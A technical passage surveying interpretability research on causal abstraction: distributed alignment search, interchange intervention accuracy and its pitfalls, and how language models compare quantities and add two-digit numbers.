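With DAS, researchers must choose in advance how many directions to use for each variable. Alpaca has 4,096 numbers at each token position, so trying every possible count at every place would take far too long. Wu and colleagues developed a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the count along with the rotation.

The difficulty is that gradient descent changes numbers by small steps, and a subspace can't have half a direction more. Boundless DAS gets around this by letting a coordinate be partly swapped. After the rotation, each variable gets a stretch of neighbouring coordinates with a start and an end, and every coordinate k gets a weight

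m(k) = σ((k − start)/β) · σ((end − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new value of the coordinate is then

(1 − m(k)) · base value + m(k) · source value

Suppose a variable's stretch of coordinates runs from 0 to 300. With β = 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of about 0.73 and coordinate 350 a weight of about 0.27. These weights change gradually as the end of the stretch moves, so gradient descent can adjust the stretch's length. β shrinks towards zero during training, and at β = 5 the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1 so that they can perform an ordinary swap.

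In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 directions. IIA stayed stable as the subspaces shrank, so most of the original directions weren't needed. In the other runs, the subspaces shrank to nothing. The search still has a lot of freedom, since the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable parameters.

### What happened when the prompt changed

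The search has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit peculiarities of the training prompts. To test this, Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the lower-bound check on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then applied it unchanged to prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The highest IIA was 94% on the first set of prompts and 95% on the second.

For the causal model with both checks, the highest IIA was 83% when irrelevant text, taken from 20 passages written by GPT-4, came before the instruction. It was also 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With this change of answers, the scores fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, where one would expect Alpaca to choose its words. Alpaca seems to make the same checks in both versions.

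These tests were more informative than the scores alone. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a copy of LLaMA with random weights, which can't do the task, and reached up to 69% IIA, about as high as the two rejected models scored in Alpaca. In the random network, the method found directions that make "yes" and "no" likely without distinguishing between them, and it could do the same for "dog" and "give". But those alignments scored 0% in every changed-prompt test.

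The boundary checks don't fully describe what Alpaca does. When Wu and colleagues used only inputs that Alpaca answers correctly, the highest IIA for the two-variable model rose from 86% to just 88%. Alpaca's errors therefore explain little of the gap. Even at the best location, about one swap in eight gave an answer that the causal model doesn't predict. On inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, the highest IIA was 71%, and the pattern across layers and tokens was similar. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. That's plausible when the price is close to one of the bounds, but IIA alone can't show it.

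### Comparing quantities with units

Price tagging compares amounts in the same currency, so the network can use the numbers as written. That doesn't work for 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the larger number belongs to the smaller length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (June 2026) studied how language models compare such quantities in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on metric and imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of the two systems.

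The obvious way to compare two quantities in different units is to convert both to a common scale. With logarithms to base 10 and metres as the common unit, 110 cm becomes 2.04 − 2 = 0.04 and 1.2 m becomes 0.08 + 0 = 0.08. The difference is −0.04, so the second length is larger. A network could also subtract the logarithms of the numbers first, 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96, then those of the units, −2 − 0 = −2, and add the two results. This gives −0.04 again, because it is the same sum in a different order. The two methods differ only in their intermediate variables, so telling them apart requires interchange interventions.

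Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to look for the number difference and the unit difference at the last token of the second unit. They took each difference from a separate source input and predicted the answer from the sum of the two. Each variable had 512 directions. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so guessing scores 50%. On metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, IIA on new examples was about 88% in layer 8 and 92% to 96% in layer 20, depending on the random starting point of the search.

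They compared this with three alternatives: the two converted quantities, the four separate components (both numbers and both units), and the number difference with the two units kept separate. All three did better than guessing but worse than the two differences at every layer reported. The ranking stayed much the same across models, unit systems and subspace sizes. The models therefore seem to compare numbers with numbers and units with units before combining the results.

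It is less clear that they do so by "heuristics", the word in the paper's title. Sasaki and colleagues use it for cues that help predict the answer but aren't the full rule, such as which number is larger. But all four causal models in the DAS experiment compute the correct answer for every input, so a network that followed the number-and-unit model perfectly would never make a mistake. DAS supports a particular order of operations here, but evidence for heuristics has to come from the networks' errors.

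Those errors cluster where the two quantities are nearly equal, which would also happen if the model converted units imprecisely. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple formulas to the strength of each model's preference for one answer over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference on the logarithmic scale explained 69% of the variation in preference, while two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. Among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2%, and the two cues explained 76%.

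Part of this gap comes from the form of the formulas. The two cues switch value when the larger side changes, whereas the true difference entered as a linear term, which hardly changes among nearly equal pairs. When the number and unit differences also entered as linear terms, they explained only 6% of the variation among those pairs. A fairer comparison would have used a cue that switches according to which quantity is really larger, but none of the formulas contained one. Such a cue might still have done badly, given how often the models are wrong on these pairs. For lengths that mix metric and imperial units, however, the two cues explained less than the true difference (70% against 78%), and only cues that also recorded rough sizes did better than both.

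These results are for answers that a model gives immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at outputs from a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning. The model often converted the units explicitly, for example turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Predicting errors on changed prompts

A causal model that describes how a network gets its right answers should also help predict when the network will go wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer prompts correctly, including prompts that differed from those they had used to find the alignment. Price tagging was one of their five tasks.

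Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activations that should hold the variable from a run on the new prompt into runs on prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If those runs give the answers the causal model predicts, the new run probably computed the variable properly, and its own answer is probably right. A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction.

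Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with probes trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured success by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for price tagging, first on familiar prompts and then with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. This change lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

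| Method | Dollar prompts | Lira prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 79% | 63% |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 96% | 63% |
| Probe on the causal variables | 96% | 69% |
| Value probing | 89% | 78% |
| Counterfactual simulation | 91% | 86% |

The probes performed best until the prompts changed, when even the probe that read the right location lost most of its advantage over guessing. It had learned what errors look like on dollar prompts, and this apparently didn't transfer to lira prompts. Copying the variable into another run is a more general test that checks whether the later layers can still use it.

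The other tasks were choosing the right name to complete a sentence, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. Huang and colleagues tested each task with two kinds of changed prompt. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases, and they reported an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. It did best where the causal model is most complete. When they changed the language of the names, it scored 99.7%, compared with 77% for the model's confidence. When they added distracting text to the exam questions, where the causal model covers little more than the multiple-choice format, its lead was small, 81% to 77%. On longer versions of the instruction-following prompts, confidence did better, 93% to 86%.

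Counterfactual simulation needs many runs for each prompt and a causal model that has already been tested. It also predicts only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give. Still, it is a practical use for these causal models, and it lets researchers compare alignments that IIA can't distinguish. Alignments with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relation did not hold near 100%, where some early-layer locations predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the values at those locations easily whether or not it answers correctly, so mistakes must arise later.

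### Yes-or-no variables in distributed activations

In principle, a single direction can encode a yes-or-no value. The equality network came close to that, with one direction per variable giving 88% and two giving 97%. Alpaca used hundreds of directions for each boundary check. Some of these may duplicate others or have little effect, but the subspace may also encode more than a yes or a no.

The test allows for this, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "no match" in the hand-built network. In Alpaca, the subspace for "above the lower bound" might hold *how far* the price is above the bound. In the earlier example, the source price was 5.00 above its lower bound. Whether the swap copies "5.00 above" or just "above", the base passes the lower check and the predicted answer is "yes". If later layers depend only on whether the difference is positive, no swap of this kind can distinguish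 the two accounts.

Comparing quantities with units partly distinguishes subspaces that store sizes from those that store only which side is larger, because the causal model adds the two copied values. If one source supplies a larger number on the left and the other supplies a larger unit on the right, the answer depends on which difference is bigger, and the second kind of subspace couldn't determine that. The IIA of 92% to 96% in Qwen3-4B-Base therefore suggests that its subspaces store at least rough sizes.

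## Adding three numbers and evaluating logical formulas: causal models that fit only some inputs

IIA is an average, so it can hide that a causal model works on some inputs and fails on others. Pîslar and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. At the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in May 2025, they proposed a possible remedy in which different inputs get different causal models.

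### How GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 2,560 examples with prompts of the form X+Y+Z=. Only 1,000 different prompts exist, so the network had probably seen most of them in training, and its perfect accuracy doesn't rule out some memorising.

They then ran DAS at each of the 12 layers, looking for each of the seven candidate variables, from X alone to the full sum. If the subspace is large enough, the variables that pass at a layer should depend on how far the network has got with the addition:

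| What later layers read from this layer | Variables that should pass |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z separately | All seven |
| X + Y, and Z separately | X + Y, Z, full sum |
| Y + Z, and X separately | Y + Z, X, full sum |
| X + Z, and Y separately | X + Z, Y, full sum |
| Only the full sum | Full sum |

Through layer 4, DAS could find X, Y and Z separately, so the network hadn't yet combined them. At layer 11, DAS could find only the full sum. Between these layers, the scores of the other six variables changed gradually and none was perfect, but X + Y and Z scored higher than the rest. This matches the second row of the table, so where the network has added two of the numbers, they are usually X and Y.

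Pîslar and colleagues think this order arises because each token in GPT-2 can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the token for Y and the plus sign after it, the network has access to X and Y but not Z, so it can add the first two numbers before it reaches the third. It can't compute Y + Z or X + Z until it reaches Z, and by then all three numbers are available. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because each swap covers all six tokens. A search restricted to the second plus sign would show whether the network represents X + Y there.

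The full sum, which is the trivial model, scored 100% at every layer. This shows that 256 directions, out of more than 4,600 across the six token positions, are enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the network adds.

The middle layers are harder to explain. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network is at different stages for different inputs, so layer 7 might hold X + Y for one prompt and still hold X and Y separately for another. But the network could also be at the same mixed stage for every input, with later layers reading partly from X and partly from X + Y, for example. Swapping either one would then sometimes change the answer enough and sometimes not. An average over inputs can't distinguish these two possibilities. If the first is right, there should be large groups of inputs within which one causal model always works.

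### Different causal models for different inputs

A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up network that adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three numbers at once if X is larger. On (2, 5, 4), the variable for X + Y is 7, the variables for the other two algorithms are empty, and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. On (5, 2, 4), the variable for Y + Z is 6 and the others are empty.

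In a real network nobody knows the groups in advance. To find them, Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each causal model. Every input is a point, so the addition task has 1,000 points and 499,500 pairs. For each pair they run two swaps, one in each direction, using the subspace that DAS has already found. The line between the two points gets a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. The IIA within a group of n inputs is then

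IIA of the group = (sum of the weights inside the group) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The researcher sets a minimum IIA, and a greedy procedure looks for groups of inputs that meet it. For each causal model, the procedure ranks the inputs by how well they connect to the others, then goes through them in that order and adds each one that keeps the group's IIA above the minimum. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding causal model and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs it can't assign to another causal model go to the trivial model. A greedy search can miss larger groups, so its results are lower bounds.

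In an example from the paper, each number is 1 or 2, so there are eight inputs, and the minimum IIA is 0.4. The procedure finds a group of five inputs whose ten pairs have a total weight of 4.5, which gives an IIA of 0.45. The second causal model has no lines between the remaining three inputs, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs with a non-trivial causal model the *strength* of the hypothesis:

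strength = 1 − (inputs given to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

In the small example it is 5/8, or about 62%. Strength and IIA trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but a strength of zero. Assigning them all to X + Y instead gives full strength, with whatever IIA that causal model gets.

For the addition task, they applied this procedure to layer 7 with minimum IIAs of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At the higher minimums, combining X + Y with X or Y, Z with Y + Z, or Z with X + Z covered more inputs than any of the combined models did alone, and combining all the causal models covered the most. At 80%, combinations no longer had an advantage over single models.

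Two causal models unsurprisingly cover more inputs than one, since the second can cover inputs that the first doesn't. But strength doesn't reflect that the procedure scores swaps only between inputs in the same group. If the base belongs to the X + Y group and the source to the Y + Z group, the source has no X + Y value to copy, so the combined model makes no usable prediction. With two groups of 500 inputs, the strength would be 100%, but the procedure would leave about half of all swaps unscored. A single causal model that covers all 1,000 inputs has to predict those swaps correctly as well.

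### Logical formulas with 64 inputs

The second task has far fewer inputs. The network reads a formula of the form

N1(N2(X) B N3(Y))

and answers true or false. X and Y are each true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each N either negates what follows or leaves it alone. Six choices with two options each give 64 formulas.

The network could evaluate such a formula from the inside out, computing X′ = N2(X) and Y′ = N3(Y), combining them with B, and applying N1 to the result. Or it could use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (p and q)" into "(not p) or (not q)". It would then start by moving N1 inside the brackets, which gives V = N1(X′) and W = N1(Y′). If N1 is a negation, this also changes "and" to "or" or the reverse. For example, the network would rewrite "not (not X and Y)" as "X or not Y".

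Swaps can distinguish X′ from V. For example, the base "true and true" and the source "not (true and false)" are both true. X′ is true in both, so the answer should stay "true" when X′ is copied. But V is false in the source, so copying it turns the base into "false and true", and the answer should become "false". If neither formula has an outer negation, V and X′ are equal, so the two causal models make the same prediction.

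Pîslar and colleagues wrote 13 one-variable causal models, one for each quantity in either algorithm. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 small, the scores began to differ at layer 10, so they built their groups at that layer. When they required an IIA of 100%, each causal model alone covered about half of the formulas or fewer. Combining X′ with either X or N2 covered 75%, and combining N2 with V covered 88%. At 80%, every causal model and combination they compared covered all 64 formulas.

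A baseline for those percentages is the coverage we would get by swapping at a location that the network doesn't use, so that the answer never changes. X′ is true in 32 of the 64 formulas. Swapping X′ between any two of these should change nothing, so every swap matches the prediction, and the causal model with X′ covers 50% of the inputs at an IIA of 100%. Of the other 32 formulas, 16 have the same N2, so the causal model with N2 can cover those for the same reason. Together the two models cover 48 formulas, or 75%. The same argument works for X′ and X.

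So a combination can reach 75% without the network using either variable. DAS may still have found something in layer 10, but neither the coverage for X′ combined with X or N2 nor the 50% for single causal models is evidence that it did. The 88% for N2 and V is better evidence, because an unused location can't get that combination past 75%. An IIA of 80% over all 64 formulas is only slightly above the 75% that an unused location scores, because swapping X′ should change the answer for only a quarter of the pairs.

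In 2021, Geiger and colleagues ruled out such empty groups by requiring at least one impactful pair, which an unused location never has. The greedy procedure has no such rule. Addition is much less vulnerable because the answer changes whenever the swapped number does. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts share any given value of X, so an unused location would cover 10% of the prompts at an IIA of 100%.

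The experiment doesn't settle whether GPT-2 small uses De Morgan's laws. V belongs to that algorithm, but the best combination the paper reports pairs it with N2, which is just one of the inputs. The network may simply have memorised the 64 answers.

### Fitting and scoring on the same pairs

The procedure uses the same evaluation graph to form groups and to score them, so a group has a high IIA because the procedure selected it for that. A similar problem may affect the subspaces. For the logic task, DAS trained almost 3 million parameters on 4,096 pairs, which is also the total number of ordered pairs of formulas (64 × 64). Pîslar and colleagues don't mention any held-out pairs.

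*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats scores like IIA as estimates. Before running swaps, the researcher should state which inputs and interventions the claim covers. Swaps drawn at random from that population then give an average score with a margin of error. With the paper's simplest formula, 738 swaps are enough to estimate the score to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A researcher who stops when the score looks good, or who starts searching for failures halfway through, needs a wider margin or a correction for the changed sampling. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

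The researcher chose each group of inputs after seeing the results, and it would be true of any network that X + Y works on the inputs where X + Y works. A margin of error wouldn't solve this problem, because the evaluation graphs already contain every pair of inputs, so the IIA that the paper reports for a group is exact.

Large groups with an IIA near 100% show that the failures have a pattern, but Pîslar and colleagues don't say what it is. Their made-up example has a rule (X is at most 3), whereas the procedure returns a list of prompts. I would call such a list a description of where a causal model works. To count as an explanation, it should come with a property that the inputs in a group share and that could be used to predict the group of an input left out of the search.

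### Using the failures to find a missing variable

Li and colleagues added that step in May 2026. They build a similar graph but join two inputs only if the swap works in both directions, and then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The main example is the network that computes (a and b) or c. The first causal model tested was deliberately trivial, with the final answer as its only variable. DAS, limited to a single direction, found the answer almost perfectly at the last token. It also found a location at an earlier token in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%, which is too high for chance but too low for the location to hold the answer.

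The graph for that location split into two groups, one where "a and b" was false and one where it was true. Swaps usually worked within a group and often failed between them. This should happen if the location holds only c. When "a and b" is false, the answer is c, so copying c has the same effect as copying the answer. When "a and b" is true, the answer is true whatever c is. For example, suppose a and b are true and c is false in the base, while all three are false in the source. The trivial model predicts "false", but the swap replaces one false c with another, so the network still answers "true".

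The score is also consistent with a location that holds only c. If a, b and c are each true half the time, such a location should give the predicted answer for 81% of random pairs, close to the 78% that DAS reached. A separate search for c led to the same location.

Li and colleagues then made "a and b" a variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found it almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7, and less well at another token in layer 5. The graph for the layer 5 location split into groups again, and the variable a was false throughout one of them. A direct search confirmed that a is stored there. Starting from only the final answer, they had arrived at the full causal model, which combines a and b first and then combines the result with c.

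In both rounds, the boundary between the groups was more informative than the high IIA inside a group, because it showed which distinction the causal model leaves out. Where "a and b" is true, every answer is true, so no swap within that group should change the answer, and even a location the network doesn't use would pass.

Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, which slightly overstates what they did. They could recognise the boundary because they had written the formula themselves and knew the values of a, b and c for every input. On a task with unknown variables, someone would have to compare the two groups of inputs and guess what distinguishes them. Li and colleagues also conclude that the network doesn't compute "(a or c) and (b or c)", but they report searches only for the variables of the first formula. A search for "a or c" would have tested the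 alternative directly.

They trained two classifiers to extend the groups to new inputs, one using the values of a, b and c and the other using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Both classifiers could predict the group of new inputs, and their predictions mostly matched. So the groups aren't just an accident of the pairs in the graph. The combined causal models lack this check.

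### Entity binding and factual recall

Li and colleagues also tried the method on two pretrained models. In the task with people, containers and drinks, the hypothesis about list position held for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct mainly near the ends of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already noticed this by checking each position. The graph led to the same division without that check, placing the first three of the ten positions and the last one in the good group and the other six in the bad group.

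A classifier that used only the position selected new prompts with an IIA of 90%. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the IIA was 98%. A classifier can raise its score by selecting fewer prompts, so the size of the group also matters, and the position rule covers only four of the ten positions. Within those limits, this is good evidence for the hypothesis. The good group contains prompts about different positions, and most swaps within it change the answer, as they should if the hypothesis is right.

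The factual recall result is much weaker. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that encodes which language people speak in a city. They used a version of DAS that also trains the swap to leave other facts about the city unchanged, such as its country and time zone. The IIA on new pairs was 14.3%. The graph contained one dense group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

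They interpret this as a subspace that separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. A simpler possibility is that the subspace has no effect at all, which would also produce these groups, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer at "English". A classifier could predict a city's group with 90% accuracy, but that only shows that the activations contain information about the language, which a probe would also show. The method was still useful in one sense, since it showed that most of the few successful swaps were ones where the answer should stay the same.

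Li and colleagues mostly tested causal models with a single variable. They expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact, because small errors in each alignment add up.

### Learning a causal model without a hypothesis

Both methods start from a causal model that a person has proposed. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (June 2026) instead tries to learn the variables from the activations. It assumes that neurons influence neurons in later layers through a small number of hidden factors. The paper proves that if this assumption holds, the factors and the links between them form a valid causal model of the network.

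To see what the method has to recover, let A be a table with a 1 wherever neuron i influences neuron j. Let Q record which neurons feed which factors, and let R record which neurons each factor affects. Then

A(i, j) = 1 exactly when some factor k has Q(i, k) = 1 and R(j, k) = 1

The same A can usually come from different choices of Q and R, for example by splitting a factor in two without changing any link between neurons. The paper rules this out by assuming that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one neuron that only that factor affects. Under this *anchor assumption*, Q and R are unique except for the order of the factors. The values of a factor remain ambiguous because any reversible recoding of them fits the network equally well. Extra assumptions about linearity can narrow this ambiguity to a change of scale and offset.

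The theory also requires the researcher to know the number of factors. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, with linear relations in at least one direction between neurons and factors, the learned factors correlated with the true ones at 0.83 on average.

The test on trained networks used divisibility by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so one might expect a factor for each check. Five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, were trained on numbers up to a million. The factors were then fitted to ordinary activations and to activations recorded after changing one neuron at a time.

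One factor tracked whether the number was even, with an average correlation of 0.80. For divisibility by 3, the best correlation was only 0.06, though a measure that also detects non-linear relations gave 0.32. On that measure, the sum of the digits scored 0.16, hardly more than divisibility by 5 (0.14), which the paper included as an irrelevant control. Divisibility by 6 had a correlation of 0.37, but because every multiple of 6 is even, a factor that correlates with evenness at 0.80 should correlate with divisibility by 6 at about 0.36 anyway, if the test numbers are evenly spread.

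The paper says these results are difficult to interpret. The method may have missed the check for 3, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only up to a million. An interchange intervention on the learned factors could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper leaves such experiments to future work. For now, the method requires assumptions about how the neurons connect instead of a hypothesis about the algorithm. A person still has to work out what each factor means by comparing it with quantities they already have in mind.

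## Two-digit addition in pretrained language models: carries, digits and heuristics

GPT-2 small can't add two-digit numbers without extra training, but larger pretrained models can. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, gets 96% of these sums right when it has to answer at once. Schoolchildren learn to add 17 + 75 in columns: they add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2 and carry the 1, then add 1, 7 and the carried 1 to get 9, giving 92. If a language model adds this way, some part of it should represent whether there is a 1 to carry. Changing that part should change the tens digit but not the ones digit.

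### The carry-the-one causal model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned the school method into a causal model. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and one half of it compares methods for finding a given variable inside a language model. Let x₁₀ and x₁ be the tens and ones digits of the first number, and y₁₀ and y₁ those of the second. The rules are

carry = 1 if x₁ + y₁ is 10 or more, otherwise 0

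leading digits of the answer = x₁₀ + y₁₀ + carry

last digit of the answer = remainder of x₁ + y₁ after division by 10

In one example, the base input is 17 + 75 and the source input is 11 + 71. The carry is 1 in the base, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 in the source, because 1 + 1 = 2. If we set the base's carry to the source's value of 0, the leading digit of the answer becomes 1 + 7 + 0 = 8. The last digit is still 2, so the causal model predicts that the answer will change from 92 to 82.

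The paper gives two different rules for the carry. In the main text, the carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 10, but in an appendix caption the threshold is more than 9. Only the second rule is right. Under the first, 13 + 27 would have no carry and the causal model would answer 30. Nine of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits add up to exactly 10, so the first rule would get 9% of sums wrong. This is probably a slip in the text, but anyone repeating the experiment should check which rule the code uses.

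The main text and the appendix also describe the input pairs differently. The main text gives 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 as an example of a pair that doesn't change the carry, but it does. The appendix describes pairs in which exactly one of the source and the base has a carry. That description fits the example, and the test only makes sense if it is the correct one.

A more important problem with this pair is that 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. The paper's other example, which pairs 27 + 64 = 91 with 21 + 60 = 81, has the same problem, because removing the carry from the first sum gives 81. Both pairs keep the addends' tens digits and the answer's last digit fixed so that only the carry differs. This means a swap that copies the source's entire answer also passes the test, as it would under the trivial model.

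For this reason, half of the benchmark's pairs have a randomly chosen source. In one such pair, the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 30 + 47 = 77. The source has no carry, so copying its carry value into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32, while copying its whole answer would give 77.

### Scores for the carry

Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model that gets 65% of the sums right. For each model, they discarded the inputs it got wrong. At every layer, they looked for the carry at the last token of the second number and at the last token of the prompt, and kept the better of the two results.

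DAS searched for a 16-dimensional subspace. Three other methods started from an existing set of features and learned which ones to swap. The features were single neurons (here, the coordinates of the activation), principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. As a control, Mueller and colleagues also swapped the whole activation. The table gives the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

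| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

As a baseline, a swap that has no effect scores about 25% overall. It fails on all of the carry-changing pairs but passes on about half of the random pairs, where the base and the source have the same carry and the causal model therefore predicts no change. A swap that copies the whole answer scores about 50%, because it passes on nearly all of the carry-changing pairs and almost none of the random ones. In principle, a swap could reach 75% by copying the answer when the two answers are 10 apart and doing nothing otherwise.

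So even the highest score in the table, 65%, doesn't require a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues call the Gemma results chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They also looked at the two kinds of pairs separately. DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers on the carry-changing pairs, but it failed completely on the random pairs. They concluded that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the carry-changing pairs.

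They attribute the difference between the models to how each splits up numbers. Llama reads 75 and writes 92 as single tokens. Gemma splits numbers into digits and has to write the 9 before the 2, so it needs to take the carry into account before it has written anything. A child adding in columns starts with the ones digits, and so already knows the carry when writing the tens digit.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores may be poor because these models have no carry variable, or because they store it in a non-linear form that DAS can't isolate.

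### DAS, sparse autoencoders and neurons on other tasks

The same methods did much better on some other variables in the benchmark, so the failure on the carry isn't just a general weakness of DAS. One is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the base has options labelled A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct, while the source has options labelled E, Z, F and L, and the third is correct. If the swap copies the position, the model should output C, the third label in the base, whereas if it copies the answer label, the model should output F. In Llama, DAS reached an IIA of 91% for the position at the best layer.

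The next table compares the methods on several variables in Llama, with results averaged over layers. The simple questions are about the colours of objects, and their prompts contain the answer. The science questions come from school exams. The last two variables are facts about cities.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
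| Position, simple questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Position, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Country | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |

DAS has the highest score in every row, but it has the advantage of using the causal model's predictions to construct its directions. The other methods use those predictions only to choose among existing features. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features do worse than single neurons. Ideally, a variable such as a city's continent would correspond to just a few of an autoencoder's features. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available sparse autoencoders, so better ones might change the result.

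A 2025 competition invited other researchers to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part about finding variables. The team tried two extensions of DAS, one that passes the features through a simple non-linear function and one that adds a small neural network during training. In Llama, the first raised the average score for the continent from 75% to 84% and for the country from 58% to 70%. The second did about as well on cities, and raised the score for the position in simple questions from 77% to 81%.

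On the carry in Llama, the simpler version scored 53% on average and 65% at the best layer, compared with 54% and 65% for ordinary DAS. The team submitted no carry score for the other version. This gives no support to the idea that the model represents the carry non-linearly, but one attempt hardly rules it out. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible non-linear method can find variables that the model doesn't have, so a higher score would have needed further checks.

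Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, try to avoid writing out an algorithm. The researcher instead lists the possible answers for each input and states how a swap should change the model's preference among them. For the carry, each sum has two possible answers, one without the carry and one with it: 32 and 42 for 17 + 25, and 77 and 87 for 30 + 47. Suppose the model prefers 77 to 87 by 99 to 1. After the carry from 30 + 47 is swapped into 17 + 25, the model should prefer 32 to 42 by the same ratio. The method then searches for a linear subspace in which the swap has this effect.

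On the benchmark, Muratore and Mathis report results similar to those of DAS when both methods get the same amount of data and training. The targets come from the model's own probabilities, so the researcher doesn't need to know which answers are right. This is less useful for addition than for exam questions because, as they acknowledge, one has to solve a sum to list its two possible answers. The causal model also predicts 32. The researcher no longer has to program the steps of the addition, but still has to assume that there is a carry to find.

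### Accounts of addition that don't start from a carry

Other researchers started from the network's components and asked what they do during addition. Their accounts use different terms, and some mostly describe different parts of the same process.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues (2025) argue that models have separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. When they intervened on one group, its digit changed and the others mostly didn't. They found such groups both in models that process a number as one token and in models that process it digit by digit.

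Separate groups could still pass a carry between them. If the ones group did this in 17 + 75, replacing its activations for 7 + 5 with those for 1 + 1 should change the answer from 92 to 82, because the last digit would still be 2 but the tens group would no longer receive a 1. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, notes that Baeumel and colleagues' interventions failed to adjust carries properly, and that most related studies avoid sums with carries. The groups may therefore be real without explaining how the model gets the tens digit right in such sums.

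Nikankin and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) used interventions to find the individual neurons that matter for arithmetic in several open models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, and then checked which inputs activate them. About 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant layer were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic behaviour. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or a number with a particular last digit, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it.

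No single neuron of this kind can do the sum. But if some promote answers in the nineties and others promote answers that end in 2, their combined effect is strongest for 92. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that the network applies in no particular order. To test it, they switched off the neurons that respond to a given type of pattern. Accuracy fell more on sums that fit the pattern than on others, which is better evidence than the match between neurons and patterns alone.

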